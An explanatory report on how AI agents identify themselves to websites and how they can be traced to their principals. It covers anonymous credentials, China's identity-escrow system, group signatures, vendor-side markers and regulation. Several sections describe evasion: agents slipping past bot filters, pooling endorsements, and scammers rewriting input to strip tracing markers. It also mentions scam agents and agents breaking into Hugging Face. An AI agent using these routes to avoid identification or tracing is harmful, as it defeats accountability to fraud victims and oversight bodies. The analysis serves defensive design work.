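| When the agent identifies itself | Signed records | What the airline could prove later |
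|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | nothing about which agent it dealt with |
| once per session | 6 | that this agent connected on six evenings |
| once per call | 41 | that this agent made each search and the booking |
| for every message | 41 or more | also that it sent each message within a longer exchange, such as a negotiation |

If an attacker took over the session after the agent had identified itself, a per-session record would not show who made the booking. Checking each call also lets the traveller block the use of a stolen credential sooner, since the airline would refuse the next call, not just the next session.

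Each extra signature also lets the airline link another action to the agent, but it reveals less if the airline can already link those actions to each other. If a cookie groups each evening's searches, one signature links all of that evening's searches to the agent, and signing the rest reveals little more. The signatures may be the only way to connect searches that would otherwise arrive separately.

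In the Chinese system, services that require accountability check a credential on each call and keep the record, while others can accept calls without a credential. An airline could do the same within its own site by asking for a signature only at booking. It would then have evidence of the booking, which is the action most likely to end in a dispute, but no signed link to the 40 searches.

Even a signature on every message may not show which agent acted. In the Chinese system, sub-agents that use the same connection software as their parent also use its signing key. Their signatures look identical to the parent's, so an investigator can trace an action only to the group.

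### Anonymous Bot Authentication, step by step

Pairwise identifiers still let a service follow an agent from one visit to the next. Anonymous Bot Authentication, Rescorla and Barnes's alternative to Web Bot Auth, is meant to prevent this too. According to the IETF's minutes, Rescorla asked at the working group's November 2025 meeting how sites could protect themselves from bots that send too much traffic, without being able to discriminate between individual bots.

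The proposal involves two parties besides the agent. An anchor checks agents and vouches for them. A moderator controls access to a site, and may be the site itself or a company that works for it. In this example, the airline is its own moderator.

1. **Registration.** The agent, or its operator, shows the anchor that it meets the anchor's policy. The anchor might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.
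2. **Endorsement.** The anchor signs a statement that it has approved the agent. The agent can use this endorsement with any number of moderators.
3. **Zero-knowledge proof.** On its first visit to the airline, the agent doesn't show the endorsement, because the signature would identify it. Instead, its software checks the signature privately and produces a proof that the check succeeded. The proof reveals which anchor signed the endorsement, but nothing else in it. Each proof also looks different, so the airline can't recognise the agent by it.
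4. **Nullifier.** The agent sends a one-time marker calculated from a secret in its endorsement, the airline's domain and the current period. The proof shows that the agent calculated it correctly. If the agent tries to use the endorsement at the airline again in the same period, it will produce the same nullifier and the airline will refuse.
5. **Credential.** The airline accepts the proof and issues a credential with a limit, say 300 requests a day. The agent uses this credential from then on.
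6. **Use.** At each request, the agent proves that it has enough of its allowance left. The airline learns only that it does, and replaces the credential with one that has a smaller allowance.

The nullifier is a pairwise identifier with a time period added:

nullifier = hash(secret, moderator's domain, period)

The agent sends this value only when it applies for a credential, and the airline can't connect the credential's later use with that application. A service that received the value with every request could follow the agent until the period ended. The anchor must not know the secret either, or it could calculate the agent's nullifier for every service.

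In a method called Anonymous Credit Tokens, the credential works like a prepaid card whose balance only the agent can see. The card contains a one-time number that the airline doesn't see when it issues the card. The agent reveals this number when it spends from the card, and the airline rejects any card whose number it has already received. After spending, the agent gets a new card with a new hidden number.

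The agent could in principle send a fresh zero-knowledge proof with every request instead of using the credential. Rescorla and Barnes avoid this because general-purpose proofs need far more computing power and data than the credit tokens. In their design, an agent makes one resource-intensive proof, followed by many that need much less computation and data.

### What a site can and cannot do

The last column of this table follows the lists that Rescorla and Barnes give of what their system does and does not support.

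| What the site wants to do | With a pairwise identifier | With Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| limit one agent's requests | yes | yes |
| admit agents that meet a condition, such as certification or payment | yes, if someone confirms that they meet it | yes, by choosing which anchors to accept |
| treat bots differently from people, or count them separately | yes, if only bots have the identifiers | yes, depending on whether anchors also endorse people |
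| admit a good agent that shares an IP address or moves to a new one | yes | yes, as one of the anchor's agents |
| keep an allow list or deny list of individual agents | yes | no |
| audit what a particular agent did | yes | no |
| recognise services that work for it, such as an uptime monitor | yes | no |
| link an agent's visits | yes | no |

A site can still accept or refuse an anchor as a whole. If an anchor has endorsed 10,000 agents and one of them misbehaves, refusing the anchor also shuts out the other 9,999. For finer control, a site could ask for more specialised anchors, but Rescorla and Barnes warn that this would reduce privacy and make the system harder to run at scale.

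However, the airline can punish an agent that it catches in the act. When the agent presents its credential, the airline can return one with a smaller allowance, or none at all. The agent then has to wait for the next period, unless it has another endorsement. But if the airline discovers the abuse an hour later, it can't tell which credential to cancel.

The airline can't identify the agent by asking the anchor either. The anchor knows which agents it endorsed but doesn't know which of them visited the airline. If the two compared their records, they would have a list of 10,000 agents and no way to tell which one had visited. Someone defrauded by an agent would need other evidence, such as a signature on the transaction itself. This makes the method better suited to fare searches and questions to a clinic than to bookings.

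### How many agents share a credential

If an anchor has endorsed 10,000 agents under a single policy, a request with one of its endorsements could come from any of them, and an observer would need another 13.3 bits of information to identify the agent. Suppose the anchor divides its agents equally among 100 policies of 100 agents each, so that sites can distinguish, for example, travel assistants run by small companies in France. The policy's name reveals 6.6 of those bits, so an observer needs only another 6.6.

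The difference matters most when the observer has other information about the agent. If its language and software version provide 5 bits of identifying information, they narrow the 10,000 agents to about 312 on average, and the 100 to about three.

Real policies would also vary in popularity, so an agent with an unusual one would have even fewer others to hide among.

Rescorla and Barnes count all the credentials associated with an anchor as the anonymity set. But once agents hold credentials for a particular site, the site has to consider only those agents. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), which describes the design on which Rescorla and Barnes base theirs, defines the set for repeat visits this way. If 2% of the 10,000 agents have obtained a credential from the clinic, the traveller's agent is one of 200. If those 200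 were split equally among 100 policies, it would be one of two.

One remedy is to hide the anchor as well. An agent can prove that one of several anchors endorsed it without showing which one. If five anchors with similar standards each had 10,000 agents, each agent would be one of 50,000 possible agents before any site issued credentials. The site would have to give all of them the same request limit, because different limits would split them into smaller groups again. Software makers could also stop an agent from using a credential until enough other agents had the same kind.

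*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) notes that short periods leave a site with fewer nullifiers to store but divide agents into smaller crowds. A long period would also make an agent that had used up its allowance wait longer for a new one.

### Ways around the protections

An agent can get a credential for each endorsement it holds, so its total request limit grows in proportion to its endorsements. At $100 per registration and 300 requests a day per credential, someone could pay $5,000 for 50 registrations and send 15,000 requests a day. Cheaper registration would make this easier, so anchors have to limit how many endorsements they give each customer. Even if each anchor gives only one, someone with accounts at ten anchors could get ten. A site that accepts more anchors admits more honest visitors but also lets a dishonest one collect more credentials.

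Agents can also share endorsements. If one visits only the airline and another visits only the clinic, each can lend the other the allowance it isn't using. Each could then send twice as many requests as the sites intended.

Anchors may not find out which sites their agents abuse, or how badly. Schlesinger and colleagues plan to let sites report abuse rates for each anchor without identifying individuals, but that part of their July draft is still a placeholder.

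Other attacks threaten the agent's privacy. For example, an anchor that also runs a website could sign each agent's endorsement with a different key. The zero-knowledge proof hides the endorsement but shows which key signed it, so the proof would identify the agent. To prevent this, agents could compare an anchor's keys with a public record and refuse any that other agents don't see.

A site can also learn which anchor endorsed an agent by varying the list of anchors it accepts. If there are eight possible anchors, the site first accepts only four of them and sees whether the agent can respond. It then halves the remaining group twice more, and after three attempts it knows the anchor. Alternatively, the site could fill its list with invented anchors, so that the agent appears to be hiding among many anchors when only one is real.

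A dishonest site could also use the hidden allowance to identify returning agents. It could give every agent a different starting balance, then ask a returning agent a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether its balance is above 5,000. With 10,000 possible balances, 14 answers would be enough to identify one. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want agents to limit how many times they present credentials during a visit.

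The nullifier in *MoLE Protocols* could become a shared identifier because its formula includes the secret and the period, but not the moderator. An agent that used one endorsement at both the airline and the clinic in the same period would send them the same nullifier, and they could match their records. Rescorla and Barnes, who include the moderator's domain in their own formula, pointed out that the omission might prevent agents from reusing endorsements. If nobody corrects it, an agent will need a separate endorsement for each service to stay unlinkable.

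Timing can reveal connections even when the cryptography works. If an agent gets a credential and uses it a second later, the site can guess that the two events are linked. If the agent first has to fetch an endorsement from the anchor, the anchor, which may know the customer's name, could compare times with the site. Agents can avoid this by collecting endorsements in advance and waiting before they use a new credential.

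The site still sees the agent's IP address and browser fingerprint. If the traveller runs the assistant on a home computer, an address that only one household uses may identify them more reliably than any credential would. An operator could hide the address by sending all its customers' requests through the same servers, but it would then see which sites each customer visited.

### Privacy Pass, MoLE and PACT in 2026

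Websites can already accept anonymous credentials through Privacy Pass, an IETF standard that lets a visitor obtain tokens after passing a check and redeem each one at a site. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing their final form, so it can't recognise them when the visitor redeems them. But a basic token shows only that its holder passed the check. In slides from May 2026, Meunier asked how a site could limit a client that misbehaves, or how the organisation that vouched for the client could learn of the misbehaviour. *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow*, a draft that Meunier updated in August, addresses the first problem by letting a site return a new token, or some other update, when a visitor redeems one.

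MoLE addresses the same problem and lets sites choose which anchors to rely on. Schlesinger works for Google and Jackson for Mozilla. Meunier also co-wrote the Web Bot Auth proposal.

MoLE grew out of Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a project to let a site that already knows a visitor vouch for them anonymously elsewhere. *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* (Tarre, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Cloudflare was developing PACT with Mozilla, Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge, and that they planned to submit it for standardisation. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) says PACT is meant to distinguish legitimate users and authorised agents from abusive traffic without compromising privacy.

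According to Schlesinger's report, participants at a PACT workshop in May decided that AI agents in browsers count as user agents, the technical term for software, such as a browser, that acts for a person. The designs leave open whether an agent should use its user's credential or have its own. Under one arrangement in the MoLE architecture, an agent presents its user's credential, and the site can't tell from the credential whether the agent or the user is visiting. If the agent breaks the rules, the user loses some or all of the allowance. Under another, agents have separate anchors and credentials, so a site can treat them differently from people. The first arrangement hides each agent among a larger group of visitors, but only the second lets a site use credentials to count agents separately from people.

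By July, these proposals were being discussed at IETF meetings but were still at an early stage. The IETF (2026) agenda for the Web Bot Auth session on 22 July gave 40 minutes each to signed operator identifiers and Anonymous Bot Authentication. The Privacy Pass group discussed MoLE the same week, and the IETF has created a mailing list for MoLE outside any working group. The July versions of MoLE and Anonymous Bot Authentication were the work of individuals. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has not yet had significant security analysis. The privacy section of *MoLE Protocols* only lists three topics still to be covered, including how an agent can check that a site's anchors are real.

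## Tracing an agent to its principal after harm

Anonymous credentials let a website limit an agent's requests, but they don let a fraud victim find out whom the agent was working for. Identity escrow is meant to make that possible without naming the principal to every service beforehand. A third party keeps the information that connects an agent to its principal and reveals it only under stated conditions, such as a court order. The term dates to a 1998 paper by Kilian and Petrank, according to He et al., who helped build the Chinese system that would apply identity escrow to agents nationwide.

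### How China's system divides the link

The system splits the link between the police ministry and the State Information Center, a government body under the country's economic planning agency. A person registers an agent in five steps, of which the first two happen only once per person:

1. The person opens the Center's app, which passes them to the police ministry's online identity service. The service checks who they are, partly with a face scan.
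2. The ministry confirms to the Center that the person is real and sends a reference number for them, but no name. The Center issues the person a decentralized identifier.
3. The person installs the Center's software on the computer, phone or rented server where the agent runs. The agent creates a key pair, and the software registers the public key with the Center.
4. The Center issues a credential that ties the agent's key to the person's decentralized identifier. The credential contains neither the name nor the reference number. The agent also gets a public address that looks like an email address.
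5. Whenever the agent calls a service that demands accountability, the software produces a fresh proof that a verified person or organisation stands behind the agent. The service checks the proof and keeps it.

Companies register in a similar way, except that the agency in charge of business records checks their identity instead of the police.

Suppose the traveller's agent defrauds the airline. The airline has the agent's address and a signed record of each call, but it can't ask either agency for a name. It has to persuade a court or the police to trace the agent. The court or the police then order the Center to hand over the reference number behind the agent, and order the police ministry to say whose number it is.

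| Who | What they hold beforehand | What they learn from a trace |
|---|---|---|
| the airline | the agent's address and its calls to the airline | nothing, unless the authority tells it |
| the State Information Center | the reference number and the agent's key and address | that an authority is interested in this agent |
| the police ministry | the reference number and the traveller's name | that an authority is interested in this person |
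| the court or police | whatever the airline has reported | whose agent it was |

### Whether it has launched

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system would open to the public in the third quarter of that year. It is unclear whether it did. Press coverage up to early December does not seem to mention a launch, although the system may have launched quietly.

Other Chinese schemes for identifying agents did make the news and are easy to confuse with this one. 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported that officials issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes in July under a new set of national standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, started a trial of its own agent-identity network in Beijing and then in Xiamen. By October it was inviting outside developers to connect, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.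 Neither report mentions the State Information Center or a link split between two agencies.

He and colleagues' system depends on the police ministry's identity service for people, which had enrolled 40 million people and carried out 280 million checks by July 2026, according to *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (管, 2026), an article from the ministry's cyber bureau. The big Chinese shopping and messaging platforms accept the service and no longer receive the real identity of people who log in with it.

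He and colleagues have promised to publish how often authorities trace an agent, at least as a range, once they have the data and permission to release it. They say they will not treat a count of zero as a success, because it could equally mean that few people use the system.

### What its builders concede

The main limitation is that both agencies belong to the same state, so a government that can give orders to both can identify the principal behind any registered agent. Only law and official policy restrain improper requests, because no software blocks them. No one notifies the principal of a trace. Only the authority that ordered it could do so, because the Center doesn't know who the principal is and the ministry doesn't know which agent the request concerns.

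The separation may be even weaker when the police investigate, as He and colleagues' rules allow. The ministry in charge of the police already holds one half of the link, so the Center is the only outside body that must take part.

He and colleagues see a benefit in the fact that a thief or a corrupt official at one agency would get only half the link. This holds for the police ministry's half, which contains no information about agents. The Center's half is more revealing because it groups all of a person's agents under one reference number. Suppose someone steals it, and one of the traveller's agents has already revealed the traveller's identity by booking family appointments. The thief can then link the traveller's name to all the other agents in the group without the police records. A separate reference number for each agent would prevent this. He and colleagues mention that option but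 note that it would make it harder to trace several of a person's agents or block them all.

A trace also reveals more than the act that prompted it. The agent uses the same public address at every service, and services keep records of its calls. Once a court identifies the principal behind the fraudulent booking, it also knows who was behind everything else the agent did under that address, including its questions to the clinic if the clinic asked for proof.

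Auditing the traces is difficult too. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can combine the two logs to see which agents led to which people, because whoever did so would hold both halves. He and colleagues describe this as a conflict between privacy and oversight. An auditor who wants to review whole cases does face that conflict, but some checks need much less information. If both agencies logged the number of the court order behind each request, an auditor could compare the two lists and look for requests without an order, without seeing any agent or name. This would catch officials who skipped the procedure, though not a court that approved everything. He and colleagues call for an independent oversight body, published statistics and regular reviews of who may order a trace, all as future reforms.

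The Center can block a person's agents without knowing who the person is. Official procedure requires a formal request from an authorised government agency, but no software enforces this requirement. It is still undecided which agencies may make such a request, or how a blocked person could appeal.

Registration is voluntary under present law, so the traveller could run an unregistered agent, but this option becomes less useful as more services require proof. The identity service for people is also voluntary. Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* describes critics' fears that it would become mandatory and extend government surveillance. Censors removed comments expressing these fears. The cyber bureau's article counts 25 laws, rules and policy documents that now refer to the service, 8 of them from its first year in force. These references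 suggest that opting out may get harder, even though the service is still voluntary.

### The case against exceptional access

Security researchers have long opposed systems that give governments special access. Abelson and colleagues made the best-known case in two reports, one in 1997 on third parties that store encryption keys and one in 2015, *Keys Under Doormats*, on government access to encrypted data. From these reports, He and colleagues draw three objections and answer each.

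One objection is that a store of keys attracts attackers, because a single break-in exposes everyone. He and colleagues reply that their system has no single store. This fairly answers the concern about the simplest kind of theft, but it understates how much the Center's records reveal on their own.

Abelson et al. also warned that special access makes systems more complex, which creates new security holes. He et al. claim to address this only in part, by dividing the work between institutions instead of inventing new cryptography. Their system still adds an app, two government databases and software that runs beside every registered agent. A flaw in that software could affect all those agents at once.

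The remaining objection is that if one government gets access, others will ask for the same, including governments whose courts don't restrain the police. He and colleagues admit that their design doesn't solve this problem. They predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that agents will end up accountable only within groups of countries that trust each other's legal systems. If an agent registered in China harmed a clinic in Lisbon, the clinic would need help from Chinese authorities and might not get it.

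Escrowing identities is less intrusive than escrowing message keys because a trace shows who acted without unlocking private messages. Abelson and colleagues' objections are therefore weaker when applied to what a trace reveals, but just as strong when applied to who can order one.

He and colleagues suggest a test for when escrow is justified. If people have more to fear from companies than from the state, escrow protects them by keeping their names from companies. If they have more to fear from the state, they should hold their own credentials and decide what to disclose, as in the European Union's planned digital identity wallet. If courts can't restrain the authority that orders traces, nobody should set up escrow. The test is sensible, and He and colleagues show that such a system can be built, but they don't judge whether China's passes the test because they say they aren't qualified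 to do the legal analysis.

### Group signatures and shared keys

Cryptographers have designed forms of escrow in which a trace reveals only one act. In a group signature, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991, each member of a group signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with one public key for the whole group. In a common design, each signature contains the signer's identity, encrypted so that only a party called the opener can read it, and a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted identity belongs to the member who signed. The encryption is different each time, so two signatures by the same member look unrelated.

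If all the assistant's users formed one group, the airline and the clinic could each confirm that a member had signed the request it received, but they couldn't link the two requests. After a fraud, the opener would decrypt the identity in the booking, and the question to the clinic would stay anonymous. In the Chinese system, both requests would carry the agent's address.

The opener is the weak point because it can decrypt any signature at any time. A threshold scheme divides that power among *n* parties, so that at least *k* of them must cooperate. The usual method makes the secret key the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and gives each party one point on the curve. When *k* is 2, the curve is a straight line. Two points determine it, but a party with only one point learns nothing about the key, since lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. When *k*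 is 3, the curve is a parabola, and the parties need three points. In practice, each party can use its point to do part of the decryption, so nobody has to assemble the whole key.

He and colleagues consider a 2006 design by Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath the closest forerunner of their system. It uses threshold group signatures to keep people anonymous online unless they break the law, in which case only the law-enforcement agency learns who they are. He and colleagues concede that threshold schemes prevent abuse better than two separate agencies do, because an official who has copied every database still can't name anyone without the cooperation of *k* key holders. They kept the two-agency split because the police ministry's service already worked that way, and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding it.

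A threshold can also make legitimate traces more reliable. Suppose each key holder approves 10% of improper requests and is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Who must agree | Improper requests that succeed | Proper requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| both of two holders | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| any three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |

These figures hold only if the holders are independent of one another. If one government appoints all five and can order them to comply, five holders protect no better than one. He et al. expect that the state would appoint the holders in practice. A threshold scheme would give much better protection if some holders were outside the state's control, but few governments are likely to accept a tracing system that outsiders could block.

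### Certificates for connected cars

American carmakers and the US Department of Transportation have already designed a national system to make connected cars' messages trustworthy and the cars hard to track. The cars broadcast their position, speed and direction up to ten times a second to help others avoid collisions. They sign these messages so that a prankster can't fake a traffic jam or a car braking hard ahead. If each car always signed with the same certificate, anyone with radio receivers along the road could record its journeys.

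The Security Credential Management System gives each car a batch of certificates that contain no name. In the standard arrangement, a car has 20 certificates for each week and switches between them every few minutes. A three-year supply is 3,120.

Several organisations share the job of issuing them. A registration authority knows which car is asking, but it mixes the requests of many cars before passing them on. The certificate authority that signs them can't tell which ones belong to the same car. Two linkage authorities each keep a secret seed for the car and contribute a number to every certificate. In simplified form:

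linkage value = f(seed A, certificate number) XOR f(seed B, certificate number)

next week's seed = hash(this week's seed)

XOR combines two numbers so that neither can be recovered from the result without the other, and nobody can run the function *f* backwards. Each linkage authority knows only one seed, so neither can work out a car's linkage values alone.

If a car broadcasts false warnings, an investigating body called the misbehaviour authority needs the help of the certificate authority, the registration authority and both linkage authorities to connect one bad certificate to the car's others. It then publishes the car's two seeds for the current week, which are short numbers, instead of a list of up to 3,120 certificates. Other cars can use the seeds to calculate all the car's linkage values from that week onwards and ignore any message that carries one of them. Nobody can reverse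 the hash, so the car's journeys in earlier weeks stay unlinked.

This process excludes a car without naming its owner. A similar process could let forums that use pairwise identifiers warn each other about an agent that posts spam. If the identifiers came from two seeds, the authorities could publish the seeds and every forum would recognise the agent from then on. The agent would also lose its privacy, since any service could link its later visits, so a mistaken or malicious accusation would do real damage. A banned user could start again with a new agent unless the registration authority limited how many each person could have.

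Agents would need far more certificates than cars. If a research agent contacted dozens of websites to answer one question and gave each a different certificate, it would use up a car's weekly supply of 20 before it finished.

A car that broadcasts its position can be tracked even if it never runs out of new certificates. In *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* (2010), Wiedersheim and colleagues found that an eavesdropper who could hear all the messages in an area could reconstruct long journeys for most vehicles, even when they changed pseudonyms. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 1.4 metres between messages. If messages under one certificate stop and messages under a new one start 1.4 metres further along the same lane, they almost certainly come from the same car. The attack requires receivers throughout the area, which is expensive on roads. For agents, a bot-filtering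 company that works for many websites may already have comparable coverage. An agent that changes its key halfway through a booking is as easy to follow as the car, because its next request continues where the last one stopped.

### Tracing an agent that shows no identifier

All these systems require the agent to have registered beforehand. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace unregistered agents. Most capable agents rely on an AI model that a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own servers. Whatever the agent reads usually passes through the vendor, which records each call under a customer account. The victim can see what the agent does but not which account it runs under, and the vendor doesn't know what the agent is doing elsewhere. A marker in the text that the agent reads can link the agent's actions to the account.

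1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, which might be the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority places a marker where the agent will read it, for example in a reply to the agent's message, and notes the time.
3. It asks each vendor to search the calls made around that time.
4. The vendor finds the session that contains the marker. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the authority the details if the law requires it.

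When nobody is trying to avoid detection, the marker can be a meaningless code, such as an order number. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, or 31 bits, which is more than enough to identify one session among those active within a few minutes. The code may be lost if an agent phones instead of writing, or if its software summarises pages before the model reads them.

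A scammer can also deliberately rewrite all incoming text. Chocron and colleagues therefore use a second kind of marker, made up of properties of the content itself, such as a caller's mood or a web page's layout. The authority secretly picks a few properties from a long list and works them into what the agent reads. A program at the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. Rewording a message doesn't remove the caller's anger, and a scam agent that no longer detects anger will probably be worse at manipulating people.

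Chocron and colleagues tested markers in three settings. They generated 200,000 conversations with an AI model and used about 180,000 unmarked ones to check for false matches. They marked 10,000 real web pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. They also had a hacking agent attempt 15 security puzzles, with 300 unmarked attempts for comparison. Codes were detected almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them, and Chocron and colleagues report that markers based on meaning withstood deliberate rewriting.

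A false match is the error that matters most to an innocent customer, and it is hard to measure in a small test. Even if none of the 300 unmarked puzzle attempts had matched, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a vendor with 100,000 active sessions would flag about 1,000 innocent ones. The larger collections can rule out much lower rates, but their conversations were artificial, and real customers' conversations may differ.

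The authority also has to decide how many of its chosen properties a session must contain. Suppose the list has 30 properties, each of which appears in one ordinary session in ten, and the scammer manages to remove 10 of the 30 from everything the agent reads. If the properties are independent and the vendor's program never misses one, the choice has these effects:

| Properties that must match | False matches among 100,000 sessions | Chance that the scammer escapes |
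|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 856 | 19% |
| 4 of 5 | 46 | 55% |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 33% |

A stricter rule protects innocent customers but lets more scammers escape. Requiring six of nine gives fewer false matches and fewer escapes than four of five, though the scammer still escapes more often than under three of five. But the authority would have to fit all nine into the conversation without raising suspicion. Escaping also leaves the scammer with a less capable agent. Chocron and colleagues want the vendor to treat its matches as a shortlist for investigators, which seems right given these numbers.

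### What tracing through vendors depends on

An operator who runs an AI model on private hardware leaves no vendor logs to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents, and argue that even criminals tend to prefer the stronger models that vendors host. The best downloadable models are now only months behind the hosted ones, so a scammer who uses one gives up less capability than before.

The authority also needs to know where the agent will go next. This is easy if the agent answers messages, and much harder if it makes one fraudulent booking and disappears. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough piece of text can act as a marker if it is unique among the sessions searched. An airline might be able to use a sentence from its own earlier reply to the agent, if the vendor still has the log.

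A match identifies whoever pays for the model, who may not be the principal. If a small company builds the traveller's assistant on another company's model, the vendor's records identify the small company, which would need its own records to find the traveller. The authority may also have to ask every vendor, since the agent's behaviour may not reveal which model it uses. Hugging Face would have had this problem in July 2026. A file with a distinctive name in a folder the intruders were searching might have led to OpenAI within hours, but only if OpenAI had received the request and searched its internal test logs as well as its customer logs.

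With this method, the traveller does not have to show any identifier to the airline, the clinic or the recruiter. However, the vendor must keep what the agent read and wrote, linked to an account. Those logs can contain the clinic's letter, the job application and the reason for the aisle seat, all in full, which is more than any agent identifier described so far gives any single company. Many vendors already keep such logs for billing or to detect misuse, so the method may not create them. But it gives vendors a reason to keep them longer, and gives outsiders a standard way to search them.

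Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor run the search itself and show the authority nothing from unrelated sessions. The vendor would accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and record them. These safeguards are assumptions about how vendors and authorities will behave, much like those in He and colleagues' system. The method itself doesn't distinguish a harmful agent from a harmless one. A government could place a marker on a page about an illegal protest and ask vendors which customers' agents had read it, even if none of them had harmed anyone. The vendor would also have to keep the request secret from the customer.

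Deleting logs quickly would limit this kind of misuse, because if a vendor kept them for only a week, a search could cover only that week. But people often discover a fraud when a bill arrives a month later, and by then the record that could have led to the principal would be gone.

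## Who can require agents to identify themselves, and which agents will not

Someone planning a fraud has good reason to run an agent with no identifier, or with one that points to somebody else. An honest user has no such reason and will probably accept whatever identifier the agent's operator supplies. Voluntary identification therefore creates a selection problem, in which honest people's agents become easier to track while the agents that prompted the concern stay hard to trace.

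A service could treat a missing identifier as a warning sign, but how reliable that sign is depends on how many honest agents carry identifiers. Suppose a million agents visit a service, 10,000 of them are malicious, and 9,000 of those carry no identifier.

| Honest agents with an identifier | Honest agents without one | Malicious agents without one | Malicious share of those without one |
|---|---|---|---|
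| 20% | 792,000 | 9,000 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,000 | 47.6% |

When 20% of honest agents have identifiers, an agent without one is barely more likely to be malicious than the average agent, since 1% of all agents are malicious. At 99%, a missing identifier is a strong warning sign, but nearly every honest agent is trackable, and a service that refuses agents without identifiers turns away 9,900 honest agents along with 9,000 malicious ones. In every row, 1,000 malicious agents get in with an identifier.

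The table also holds only if the service can recognise an agent that doesn't declare itself. Six of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested got past Cloudflare's free controls, and Loosemore advises organisations to prepare for many agents that look exactly like a logged-in customer.

An agent that identifies itself honestly may also lose access to websites immediately. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray visited the 10,000 most popular websites with software that changed only the name it gave in the User-Agent line. When it called itself ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's assistant gives when it fetches a page for someone, 21% of sites refused it and another 5% sent a different page from the one they sent a browser. Only 0.5% refused it when it claimed to be Firefox. Most of the refusals were not covered by any published policy.

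These figures don't quite show that sites punish honesty, because the researchers' software was only posing as ChatGPT. AI companies publish the network addresses their agents use, so a site that checked was right to turn away an impostor. A bot with an invented name, which is closer to an honest newcomer, was refused by 5.7% of sites. Chen and colleagues also requested 326 pages through Anthropic's page fetcher, which works from a published address. It received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation. Giving a name therefore helps an agent if it can prove the name, and may hurt it otherwise. Someone who runs an agent at home usually can't prove its name, and will get more pages if it passes for a browser.

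### Asking at the point of a consequential act

A service can require identification from every visitor, human or software, before an act that could do serious harm, such as opening an account or making a large payment. It then doesn't have to find the agents that hide. An agent could still browse without giving its identifier, but it couldn't do anything that requires identification.

Loosemore would also add safeguards to the action: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These protect people even when an agent gives no evidence of who runs it, or when it uses its owner's login, which shows that somebody controls the account but not that a person took the action.

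This approach suits the traveller fairly well, since the fare searches and the question to the clinic would need no credential. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that the law should make agents identify themselves and their principals to the platforms they use, and in return make platforms disclose which agents they block and why. It also argues that an agent should presumptively be able to do whatever its user may do, and notes that this conflicts with the identification requirement when the user is entitled to read something anonymously. The conflict would mostly disappear if services took this approach and asked agents for identification only where they would ask a person for it.

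But some agents can do harm without passing through a checkpoint. A scam agent can phone its victims, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not open accounts under their own names. Other harm comes from repeating an act that is trivial on its own, such as loading a page a million times. A checkpoint also can't do much about an agent that uses someone else's valid identifier.

### What governments have done

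Most official work on agent identity is still advice. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how organisations should identify their agents. One question in its paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), was whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk planned for November.

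NIST took a clearer position in August. *Back to the Future* argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. It recommends short-lived credentials because thieves can reuse long-lived ones. As with delegation tokens, a short lifetime does little to prevent tracking if the identifier stays the same. The advice is also easier for a company to apply to agents it controls on its own systems than for a shop to apply to strangers' agents.

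The same month, Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that would include AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) likened the system to a digital birth certificate. Cossa was talking about the government's own networks, where his office planned to start pilots in the autumn. An agency can refuse every unregistered agent on a network it owns, so the selection problem is much smaller there than on the open web.

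The European Union requires disclosure but not an identifier. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which applies from August 2026 under the Act's timetable, companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the traveller's assistant phones the clinic, the receptionist should learn that the caller is software, but the assistant does not have to say which copy it is, who operates it or whom it is calling for. A million assistants could give the same notice, so it would not help anyone track the traveller or help a fraud victim find the principal.

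### Amazon against Perplexity

A website's terms of service can also require agents to identify themselves. Amazon's do, and they also restrict agents to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a User-Agent line that Amazon could have used to recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking) and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of users' Amazon accounts while the case continued.

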